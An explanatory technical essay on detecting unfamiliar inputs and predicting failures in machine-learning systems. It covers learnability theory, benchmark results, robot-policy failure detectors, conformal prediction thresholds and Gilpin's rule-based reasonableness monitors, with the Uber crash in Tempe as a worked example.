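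One proposed remedy is to measure typicality, or whether an input lies in the region where most of the data fall. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 10,000 dimensions, almost every point is about 100 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but its distance of zero is very untypical. If the monitor instead checks the average of the 10,000 coordinates, which is close to zero for almost every point, the centre looks typical. So a typicality test also requires someone to decide which property to check.

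Modern image generators have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a network trained to remove noise from ImageNet pictures, and used its error on each image to score how unfamiliar the image was. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed completely on textures. The network often reconstructed noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them. The researchers suggest that such models rely more on low-level correlations between pixels than on what a picture shows, as earlier work had found for another type of generative model.

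### When detection can be learned

Experiments can only show that particular detectors fail. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any algorithm could succeed. Their algorithm receives familiar examples only and must choose a rule for classifying future inputs, some of which are unfamiliar. If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the rule's error is:

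R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

R_in is the error on familiar inputs, and R_out is the error on unfamiliar ones. The algorithm is given neither α nor the unfamiliar distribution. Detection counts as learnable over a collection of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error at a rate that holds for every pair.

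Detection is impossible in this sense if the collection includes every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because some of those pairs overlap. For example, with one familiar class, a rule that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the best error on each is zero. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if the best error on any mixture of the two equals the weighted sum of these separate best errors, which is also zero. When the distributions overlap, no rule can get arbitrarily close to zero error on the mixture, so this condition fails.

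For the drone, an overlap might be a grey smudge that is sometimes a distant bird and sometimes a distant balloon. The monitor should accept the smudge if balloons are rare and reject it if they are common, but it cannot learn from pictures of birds how common balloons are.

Removing the overlap doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues consider all pairs whose familiar and unfamiliar inputs occupy separate regions, and prove that detection is still not learnable under three assumptions:

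- For every input, at least one available rule would flag it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest set of points which they can divide in every possible way.

Finite VC dimension normally helps, because it makes ordinary classification learnable, and neural networks of a fixed size generally have it. For fully connected networks, and for softmax and energy scores built on them, the theorem leads to the result that detection over all separated pairs is learnable, with a large enough network, only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but the number of possible 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures is about 7,400 digits long, so a guarantee that relies on this finiteness is of little practical use.

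The positive results apply to narrower collections. If the collection contains a finite number of familiar distributions over a bounded set of inputs, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, one rule must be close to the best possible on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues regard the finite case as the practical one, because engineers only have a finite number of datasets. But the condition depends on what the unfamiliar data could be, so engineers cannot confirm it from the training data alone.

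Detection is also learnable under suitable conditions if a minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues leave near-OOD detection as an open question and warn that in some near-OOD tasks the two kinds of input may overlap. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the theory to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Impossibility results hold there too, so the difficulty is not just in choosing a threshold.

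Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of training examples depend on the familiar distribution, so harder cases may need more data. Even then, separation alone is not enough. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension would suffice whenever a perfect rule exists. In the counterexample, each available rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Any finite sample of familiar numbers leaves infinitely many candidates for the number to reject, so training on familiar numbers cannot identify it.

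They also show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) over all separated pairs, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

The result changes if engineers know that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. This method closely resembles the nearest-neighbour detector, except that the theorem assumes engineers know τ in advance. If they also know a limit on the size of the familiar region, the same amount of training data is enough for every pair in the collection.

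Garov and Chaudhuri show that near-OOD detection can also be learnable without a gap, if the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar data changes smoothly and engineers know a limit on how fast it changes. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such properties. So the impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that would hold without any assumptions about what the drone might meet, but they are not evidence that a particular detector will fail in a particular city.

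### Ignoring harmless change and detecting it

Inputs can also be unfamiliar because familiar kinds of things look different, which is called covariate shift. A drone's classifier should recognise trees at night as well as by day, so engineers train it on darkened, shifted and noisy copies of pictures, and choose network designs that respond in the same way wherever an object appears in the frame. The better this works, the less useful the classifier's confidence is for detecting that night has fallen. Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier's predictions to detect covariate shift directly conflicts with how engineers should design classifiers.

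Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about example outliers, shows the conflict in reverse. In the experiment by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier, it improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of new classes on most datasets, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on the classifier's own ten kinds of object, both in covariate-shifted pictures and in ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of pictures will also be unsure about unusual pictures of things it knows.

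Benchmarks can hide the conflict by rewarding only one of the two aims. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a test that treats ImageNet-Sketch and two similar collections as unfamiliar, although they show ImageNet's own classes in unusual forms. A classifier should recognise a sketch of a goldfish, but this test counts it as a failure if the model does so confidently. The test used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One detection method accepted more of the shifted images with four training examples per class than with one. One hypothesis in the paper is that CLIP's strong generalisation may make it overconfident.

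A separate monitor of raw image properties, such as the brightness check in the runway system, partly avoids the conflict because it can detect dusk without making the classifier less robust. But it would raise an alarm every evening, even if the classifier still worked perfectly. Whether an alarm is warranted depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes in the dark, which a brightness check doesn't measure.

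### How far do the replies reach?

The best-supported reply to these criticisms is that broad pre-training helps, because a network that has learned from varied images has more features with which to notice something new. Li and colleagues, who accept this, compared 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detection. Above about 75% accuracy, results on ImageNet-OOD depended more on the pre-training data, and they rose sharply for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having already seen similar things. That is useful to an operator, but it is little evidence that the networks would detect objects that were also missing from the pre-training data.

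*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, built from pictures that ImageNet's creators had included by mistake. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, under the label "electric ray". Human annotators checked each picture using image searches and AI-generated descriptions, and kept 655 whose subject they could name and which belonged to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Because these pictures went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, a detector cannot use differences in style or source to tell them apart.

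The researchers paired eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detectors. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet had an FPR@95 of 80.2% with its best detector. DINOv3-7B, a far larger network with much broader pre-training, had the best result, but its rate was still 64.4%. They also tested models that match images with text, and no combination of model and detector got below 51%. For one strong network, the rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, the hand-checked dataset introduced in *In or Out?*.

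These pictures are an unusually severe test, since people had already mislabelled each one. They make up only 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images, so the results do not predict how often a deployed monitor would fail. People also had trouble telling whether a picture belonged to an ImageNet class. Of the 2,597 doubtful pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed, 962 did belong to one, and the annotators could not settle on a label for another 980.

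Detectors often catch inputs that are very different from the training data. The theory supports this when there is a known gap, and so do many of the earlier benchmark results. But the inputs have to differ in the quantities that the detector measures. No logit-based score could detect the striped textures described earlier, and the diffusion transformer had the same trouble with textures in general. A person looking at a picture can't reliably predict whether a detector will flag it.

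Another reply is that some reported failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran checked a detector of unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test counted office memos as unfamiliar, but the model had been trained on memos, and they were still in the data used to fit the detector, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. With memos removed and the model retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But when he looked for signs of the same fault in 24 standard benchmark pairings, only one looked suspicious, and he attributes that one to the two datasets being hard to tell apart. Faults of this kind probably don't explain the weak results on standard benchmarks.

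The most practical reply is that a deployer may know which shifts to expect. A drone operator knows that night will fall and may know that a balloon festival is held every August. The operator can collect pictures of both, train the classifier on trees at night and add a class for balloons. This fits the theory, in which detection becomes learnable once the range of possible unfamiliar distributions is narrow enough. It also fits the experiments, since Li and colleagues could pick the useful feature directions and gain more than 10 percentage points because they knew the unfamiliar data.

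The gain is limited to shifts the operator expected. Directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and the extra "unfamiliar" class described earlier recognised bottles after training on cups but did not recognise hamsters. Li and colleagues point to autonomous driving as a case where engineers can be sure that unfamiliar things will appear, but those things differ each time.

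## Can a monitor predict failure instead of unfamiliarity?

Engineers can say what counts as a mistake even when they can't list the unfamiliar things a system will meet. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject the inputs that a particular model gets wrong. These inputs are outside the model's scope, so they call this out-of-model-scope detection.

### What changes when errors are the target

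Suppose a drone's classifier was trained only on daytime pictures. It then labels 900 new daytime pictures and 100 night pictures, and mislabels 45 of the daytime pictures and 20 of the night pictures. A monitor that recognises night perfectly has an AUROC of 1 as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. It flags all 100 night pictures, which catches 20 of the 65 mistakes and raises 80 false alarms. As a detector of mistakes, the same monitor has an AUROC of only 0.61.

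Guérin and colleagues found this kind of gap on popular image datasets. Very good results at detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on that task did not show which was best at catching errors.

The choice of target also affects how engineers build a monitor. Many monitors store features of the training images as examples of normal operation, including those of any images the model misclassifies. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out the misclassified images produced better monitors. The activation records described earlier already exclude them.

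Errors are harder to collect than unfamiliar pictures. Someone has to know the right answer for every test picture, and a model that is wrong 1% of the time makes only ten errors per thousand pictures. The results also depend on the mix of test pictures. If the drone later flies mostly at night, the counts above no longer show how well its monitor works.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

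Dario and colleagues apply this idea to the runway detector described earlier, and classify its monitors by where they get their information. An OOD monitor uses only the input, while an out-of-model-scope monitor uses the model's features or outputs. Softmax confidence, energy and feature distances belong to the second category, although much of the literature presents them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A strange feature vector can result from a strange image or from the model encoding an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish the two. The researchers want engineers to judge all out-of-model-scope monitors by how well they identify the model's errors.

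In their experiment, a small neural network draws a box around the runway. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match a runway. A box matched if its overlap with the true box covered at least 70% of the two boxes' combined area. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

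| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the network would also be wrong on about 20% of the rejected images. The two input checks did hardly better, so on these images they did little to predict where the network would fail. This test is slightly unfair to the position rules, which are meant to keep the system within its intended conditions. The check of internal values caught about as many errors as either input check and rejected fewer than half as many correct results.

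Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use, though fully judging the tradeoff would require system-level measures of how each rejection affects the aircraft.

The ranking changed when the researchers damaged the images with fog, blur, noise or extra brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The check of internal values caught errors on only 4.7% of images and missed errors on 76.9%. It relies on values computed by the network, which the noise also disrupts. The monitor based on image statistics caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Under light noise, it still rejected 99.8% of images, although the network was right on 68%.

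Dario and colleagues found that a monitor built to predict errors worked better than an input check under ordinary conditions but could not replace one when conditions changed a lot. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the error monitor on the rest.

### Reading a robot policy's internal state

Engineers have a stronger reason to predict failure in robots that follow written instructions. A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and its users may give it a new task at any time. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such policies succeed on 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training and on 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would stop many attempts that would have succeeded.

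Their detector, also called SAFE, reads the numbers that the policy's final layer computes just before the policy turns them into movements. Gu and colleagues combine these numbers into one vector, e_t, at each timestep t. A small network g followed by a sigmoid function σ converts the vector into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

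To train the network, the researchers let the policy attempt many tasks and label each run y = 1 if it failed and y = 0 if it succeeded. Training minimises this loss:

L = Σ_runs [ y Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y) Σ_t s_t ]

The score at timestep t can't exceed t, so the first term pushes every output in a failed run towards 1. The second term pushes every output in a successful run towards 0. Another version of SAFE uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one timestep to the next. Both versions are small enough to add less than a millisecond per step.

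Gu and colleagues tested SAFE with several policies in simulation. One simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longer, and a detector that only counted timesteps would have scored perfectly. To prevent this, they scored every run of a task only up to the length of that task's shortest run.

Averaged over the simulated tests, the running-total version had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best competing method on unseen tasks, a nearest-neighbour distance that used features from both successful and failed runs, reached 0.74. Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 on seen tasks to 0.67 on unseen ones. The policies' own output probabilities were much less useful, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62 on unseen tasks.

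However, SAFE's advantage was much less useful on a real robot arm. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and kept three tasks out of training. SAFE's AUROC was 0.87 on the seen tasks and 0.64 on the unseen ones, which was still the best result of any method they tried.

The researchers suggest that the real robot's failures were too varied. In one of the simulated tests, failed runs of different tasks fell in the same region of feature space, largely because the policy tended to fail in the same way, moving the arm into strange positions. When the researchers plotted the real robot's failures, they found no such common region.

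To measure how early the alarms came, the study had people watch videos of failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. In simulation, SAFE often raised its alarm before that moment, and with one policy it predicted 40% of the failures after only the first timestep. The robot can't have dropped a pot by then, so an alarm that early probably reflects something about the task or the starting scene that tends to lead to failure, and the same feature may not predict failure in a new task. Other failures were hard to predict because the robot seemed to be doing well until it ran out of time.

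### Finding the moment when a run goes wrong

SAFE's training labels are wrong for part of almost every failed run. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the loss treats the good grasp as a failure too. Two detectors from 2026 are designed to correct this.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, still use one label per run, but do not apply it to every timestep. Their first loss compares a failed run with a successful one, using only the highest score in each:

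L_inter = max(0, m_r − highest failed score + highest successful score)

The margin m_r sets how far apart the two peaks should be. The second loss finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score, treats it as the start of the failure, and asks for the average score from then on to exceed the earlier average by a margin m_o:

L_intra = max(0, m_o − average after the rise + average before the rise)

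Suppose the scores in a failed run are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. With m_r = 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training continues to push the two runs' highest scores apart. The sharpest rise is from 0.2 to 0.7, and the averages before and after it are 0.15 and 0.75. These differ by more than m_o = 0.5, so the second loss is zero. The first two timesteps can therefore keep their low scores even though the run failed.

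In simulation with three policies, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy on unseen tasks ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for SAFE's running-total version. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. For the policy on which Hide-and-Seek scored lowest, a nearest-neighbour distance did almost as well (0.70 against 0.71).

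On a real robot, Park and colleagues report 0.91 for unseen tasks with cubes and 0.97 for unseen kitchen tasks. SAFE reached 0.80 and 0.88 in the same tests. These tests used a different measure, robot and tasks from SAFE's real-robot result above, so much of the large gap between that result and Park and colleagues' figures may have nothing to do with the detector.

Park and colleagues also used a time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for late alarms. On unseen tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.66 with the policy OpenVLA and 0.71 with the policy π0, while SAFE scored 0.59 and 0.65. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, marked the start of each failure on the videos, and Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to those times.

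*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) has people label some runs timestep by timestep. To limit the labelling, the researchers first train a detector on signals computed from the robot's planned movements. The policy π0, for instance, plans 50 movements, carries out five and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. One signal is the average distance between the movements that the old and new plans assign to the same moments. Two others measure the size of the movements. People then label the runs about which the detector is least certain, up to 15% of the runs from the seen tasks, and the researchers train the detector further on those labels.

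The first stage was a poor detector on its own. With π0, its AUROC for individual timesteps on unseen tasks was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and the repeated attempts produce plans that are consistent with each other. The human labels corrected much of this.

Ma and colleagues trained on three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven. The table gives the AUROC of the better version of each detector on those seven.

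| Policy | FailureSpot, whole runs | Best competitor, whole runs | FailureSpot, timesteps | Best competitor, timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| π0-FAST | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| OpenVLA | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The large improvement appears only with π0. For whole runs of OpenVLA, every detector performed close to chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that FailureSpot does worse there because OpenVLA plans one movement at a time, which leaves no overlap between plans to compare.

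The number of training tasks probably matters as much as the choice of detector. When Gu and colleagues trained SAFE's running-total version on seven LIBERO-10 tasks, its AUROC on the other three was 0.73 for both OpenVLA and π0. When Ma and colleagues trained it on three tasks, its AUROC on the other seven was 0.55 for OpenVLA and 0.68 for π0. The comparison is only rough evidence because the two studies used different runs and task splits, but the drop is larger than most of the differences between detectors.

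At the threshold that gave FailureSpot its best balanced accuracy, its average alarm time was earlier than the average time at which people marked the start of failure. Some alarms may still have come too late, because very early alarms can offset late ones in an average.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

All of these robot detectors need a threshold, which their designers set with conformal prediction. This method uses successful runs held out from training, called calibration runs, to choose a threshold with a stated false alarm rate.

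The first step is to reduce each run to one number. Failure scores can rise naturally during a run, especially running totals, so the threshold has to change over time. Let μ_t be the average score at timestep t in successful runs, and w_t the usual spread around it. The most unusual moment of run i is:

S_i = max_t (s_t − μ_t) / w_t

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever s_t > μ_t + q·w_t, run i triggers at least one alarm exactly when S_i > q. Engineers can estimate μ_t and w_t from successful runs outside the calibration set, so that they treat all the calibration runs alike. They then need to choose q.

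Suppose there are n calibration runs and one new run that is also going to succeed. Assume that the n + 1 numbers are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, and that no two are equal. Then the new run is equally likely to have the smallest number, the second smallest, or any other rank up to n + 1. For a chosen false alarm rate α, let

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

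where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest calibration number. The new run's number is below q exactly when its rank among all n + 1 is at most k. Since every rank is equally likely,

P(no false alarm) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 numbers. The new run scores at or below it with probability 95/100, so the false alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any detector, even a bad one, and for any score distribution.

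The calculation also shows how many runs are needed to guarantee a given false alarm rate. If k is larger than n, no calibration number is high enough and the monitor can never raise an alarm. To avoid this, α must be at least 1/(n + 1), so the lowest false alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1% with 99 runs and 10% with nine.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. Any one set of 99 runs may give a threshold that is too low or too high. If the runs are independent, the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would not be surprising.

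The false-alarm rate also applies to whole runs, and the published detectors allow a high rate. Park and colleagues average their accuracy figures over α values of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. At 0.25, a robot that stops and asks a person for help after each alarm could interrupt a quarter of the runs it would have completed anyway.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Calibrating a detector on successful runs doesn't measure how many failures it will miss. For example, a detector that ignores the robot and gives each run a random score can still have its threshold set to produce false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but it will miss 95% of the failures.

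Engineers could instead limit missed failures by calibrating on failed runs. With 99 failed runs, they would set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and raise an alarm for any score at or above it. A new failed run would then fall below the threshold with 5% probability. This assumes that the calibration failures are exchangeable with future ones, which is hard to meet when the monitor is meant to catch new kinds of failure. The method also doesn't limit the false alarm rate. A single threshold can keep both rates low only if the detector separates failed runs from successful ones well.

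The false alarm rate may also change on a new task, because the threshold was set using successful runs of familiar tasks. Suppose the numbers for those runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 1.64. If the numbers for successful runs of a new task follow the same distribution shifted up by 1, the monitor raises false alarms on 26% of those runs. If they are shifted down by 1, the rate is only 0.4%, but the monitor will probably miss more failures, because the numbers for failed runs may have shifted down as well.

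Gu and colleagues observed this problem when they calibrated SAFE on seen tasks and applied the threshold to unseen ones. The share of successful runs without an alarm was close to the guaranteed 1 − α on two of five benchmarks and lower on the other three. None of the competing detectors met this guarantee on every benchmark. The researchers attribute these shortfalls to a difference between the calibration scores and the new ones. They had also used the calibration runs to choose the detector's settings, which is a smaller departure from the theory.

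Engineers could try to restore the guarantee by treating tasks as the exchangeable units, as if the known and new tasks were random draws from the same large collection. They would then calibrate on one successful run from each task. But the FailureSpot tests had only three seen tasks, so n would be 3 and the lowest false alarm rate the method could guarantee would be 1/4. Guaranteeing 5% would require at least 19 tasks. Recording more runs of the same three tasks would not help, because it gives no further information about how much tasks differ.

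### Repairs and what they assume

When engineers know how conditions will change, they can reweight the calibration runs. Each run's weight is the probability of its conditions in future use divided by their probability in the calibration data. The threshold is then the smallest number for which the runs at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new run's weight, and as a precaution the method treats the new run's number as higher than every calibration number.

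Suppose a drone operator has recorded 99 successful flights, 90 in daylight and 9 at dusk, and future flights will be split equally between the two. Each daylight flight gets a weight of 0.5 / (90/99) = 0.55, and each dusk flight gets 0.5 / (9/99) = 5.5. The calibration weights add up to 99. A new dusk flight raises the total to 104.5 and accounts for 5.3% of it. That leaves less than 95% of the weight for the calibration flights, so nine dusk flights are too few to set a threshold for α = 0.05, and the monitor can never raise an alarm at dusk.

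Reweighting has two further requirements. First, the calibration data must include every condition the drone will meet. If it has no night flights, no weighting can make up for them. A new task fails this requirement by definition. Second, successful flights in each condition must produce the same distribution of scores as they did during calibration.

Another repair is to calibrate for the worst case, assuming that no event's probability differs by more than ε between the calibration conditions and the new ones. The probability of a false alarm can then rise by at most ε. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% when ε is 3%, engineers calibrate with α = 0.02, which makes the threshold the 98th smallest of 99 numbers. They can do this without knowing what the shift will be, as long as they know a limit on its size.

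That limit has to be very small. In the normal distributions above, a shift of 1 corresponds to an ε of 0.38, and once ε reaches 0.05, no finite threshold can give a worst-case guarantee of 5%. Even a small ε requires a higher threshold, which makes the monitor miss more failures.

The third repair is to collect calibration runs under changed conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds objects to the scene, changes the background or rewords the instruction, and then has the robot attempt the task again. For example, "Pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" might become "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl", with a plush toy beside the cube. The runs are used to train a SAFE detector and calibrate its threshold.

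In simulated and real tests with further changes, such as new objects, different lighting and new starting positions, using the altered runs gave better results than ordinary SAFE for every policy. Accuracy was measured by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, and was averaged over nine values of α. On a real robot, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0. In simulation, altering both the scene and the instruction worked better than altering only one. F1 does not depend on when an alarm comes, so these results do not show how early the alarms came.

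The π0 result is weaker than it looks. About 58% of the test runs failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have had an F1 of 0.73. SAFECAST did beat this trivial monitor on the other real policy and both simulated ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for the real π0. These values are not comparable with the AUROC figures above, because the way they are computed from the nine α values gives the trivial monitor a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

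The altered runs also enlarged the calibration set for the real π0 policy, adding nine successful runs to the 14 collected under ordinary conditions. By the formula above, the lowest false alarm rate that 14 runs can support is 6.7%, and 23 runs can support 4.2%. The 4.2% rate would be guaranteed only if future runs came from the same mixture of ordinary and altered conditions.

Engineers therefore have to guess which kinds of change the robot will meet, but not how often each will occur. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not restore exchangeability under arbitrary shifts and that detection may get worse when a change falls outside the altered set. Their real-robot examples include plush toys, markers and black or white backgrounds. A threshold calibrated on those might stay reliable when someone leaves a different toy on the table, but there is no particular reason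 to expect it to work when the gripper starts to wear out.

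## Can rules and common-sense knowledge show that an action is unreasonable?

Engineers can write a rule without data from failed runs, which they would need to train a failure predictor such as SAFE. This is useful when a failure is too dangerous to cause deliberately, such as landing a drone on a burning roof. A program can check each planned landing against a rule that drones must not land on a fire, as long as another component has reported the fire.

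The computer scientist Leilani Gilpin developed this idea at MIT. In *Reasonableness Monitors* (2018), she proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbours are doing in light of their shared goal. If it can't, that is evidence that a part has failed or been tampered with, or that communication has broken down.

### From a description to a verdict

Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), includes a monitor for components that describe a scene in words. It uses only the component's output, so it works even if a supplier keeps the internals secret. Given the description "a mailbox crosses the street", the monitor takes four steps:

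1. A parser tags the words by part of speech and picks out the actor ("mailbox"), the verb ("cross") and the object ("the street").
2. The monitor reduces the verb to a primitive act, such as MOVE, INGEST, GRASP or PROPEL. These come from a theory by Roger Schank in which a few basic acts underlie the meanings of many verbs. To choose one, the monitor looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public network of common-sense facts, and follows the links to the nearest of several anchor words. "Cross" leads to MOVE.
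3. It uses ConceptNet again to put the actor in a broad category, such as person, animal, vehicle or object. A mailbox is an object.
4. It compares the categories with constraints that Gilpin wrote for each act. The actor in MOVE must be a person, an animal or a vehicle, so the verdict is "unreasonable", and the reason is that a mailbox can't move on its own.

Context can make the monitor accept a description it would otherwise reject. If the mailbox crosses the street "in a hurricane", the monitor changes the act from MOVE to PROPEL, because a storm can push an object, and then accepts the description. Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand as conditions of this kind.

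A second version of the monitor also judges driving plans. A script searched the Massachusetts driver's manual for sentences with words such as "if" and "then" and turned them into 221 rules, which Gilpin cut to 90. The rule language records which rules led to each conclusion, and the monitor builds its explanation from that record. For example, it rejects a plan to go at a yellow light because yellow means "stop if safe".

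Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, report that the monitor correctly classified 82 of 100 scene descriptions as reasonable or unreasonable. According to the thesis, it rejected 10 of the 50 reasonable descriptions and accepted 8 of the 50 unreasonable ones. The parser caused four of the 18 errors and ConceptNet caused 14. In one case, ConceptNet listed a hamburger as food and food as an animal, so the monitor classified a hamburger crossing the street as reasonable.

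The monitor was right on all 24 driving plans, which combined four traffic light states, three movements, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The rules worked as intended, but 24 combinations are too few to show that there were enough rules.

The larger problem is that a reasonable description can still be false. Gilpin wrote the 100 descriptions herself, and she points out that real image captions usually describe plausible scenes, and are wrong because they don't match the picture. The monitor doesn't use the image, so it would accept "a man crosses the street" whether or not there was a man. Conversely, a strange description may be true in a novel situation.

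### Reasons that people can check

A rule-based monitor gives reasons that an engineer can inspect, unlike a distance in feature space. Engineers can also change one rule without retraining anything. For instance, Massachusetts law allows drivers to turn right on a red light, but most intersections around Boston ban it, so a car there needs a different rule.

Written rules can contain mistakes, but readers can find them. In Gilpin's *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (2019), the pedestrian rule marks the car as violating the safe-driving policy when someone is in its path. The version printed in the thesis swaps the two verdicts, which anyone can see by comparing the two versions. This is probably an error in the printed listing, since the monitor passed all its driving tests.

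People may also accept a bad reason. In Gilpin's user study, 100 people recruited online rated how convincing 40 explanations were, giving an average of 3.94 out of 5. These ratings don't measure whether people could tell a sound explanation from an unsound one, and the hamburger explanation has the same form as the correct ones. Gilpin warns in the thesis that relying on human ratings can reward persuasive systems over transparent ones.

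### When the parts of a car disagree

Gilpin's thesis extends the method to whole vehicles with an architecture called Anomaly Detection through Explanations. Her main example is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to the preliminary accident report, the car's radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact. The car's software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle.

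Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, a driving simulator, and gave each of three subsystems its own monitor. The height in the lidar description below comes from her talk *Identifying Multimodal Errors Through Explanations* (2020).

| Subsystem | Description | Verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Vehicle, bike, unknown object | Unreasonable: the labels have nothing in common except a possible shared location | Discount |
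| Lidar | Moving object, 5 feet tall | Reasonable: a large moving object | Avoid |
| Brakes, steering and power | Moving quickly and straight for ten seconds | Reasonable: consistent with recent history | Proceed |

Two subsystems are behaving reasonably, but one recommends avoiding the object and the other recommends carrying on. A component called the synthesizer settles the conflict with a ranked list of priorities, which puts passenger safety first. Under its rule, the passenger is safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction and there is no threat, where:

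threat(x) ⇔ moving(x) and near(x) and large(x)

The object the lidar detected meets all three conditions, so continuing straight is not safe. The synthesizer relies on the lidar data and recommends that the car veer and slow down, because the car is going too fast to stop suddenly. It discounts the vision system's labels but keeps the evidence that something was there.

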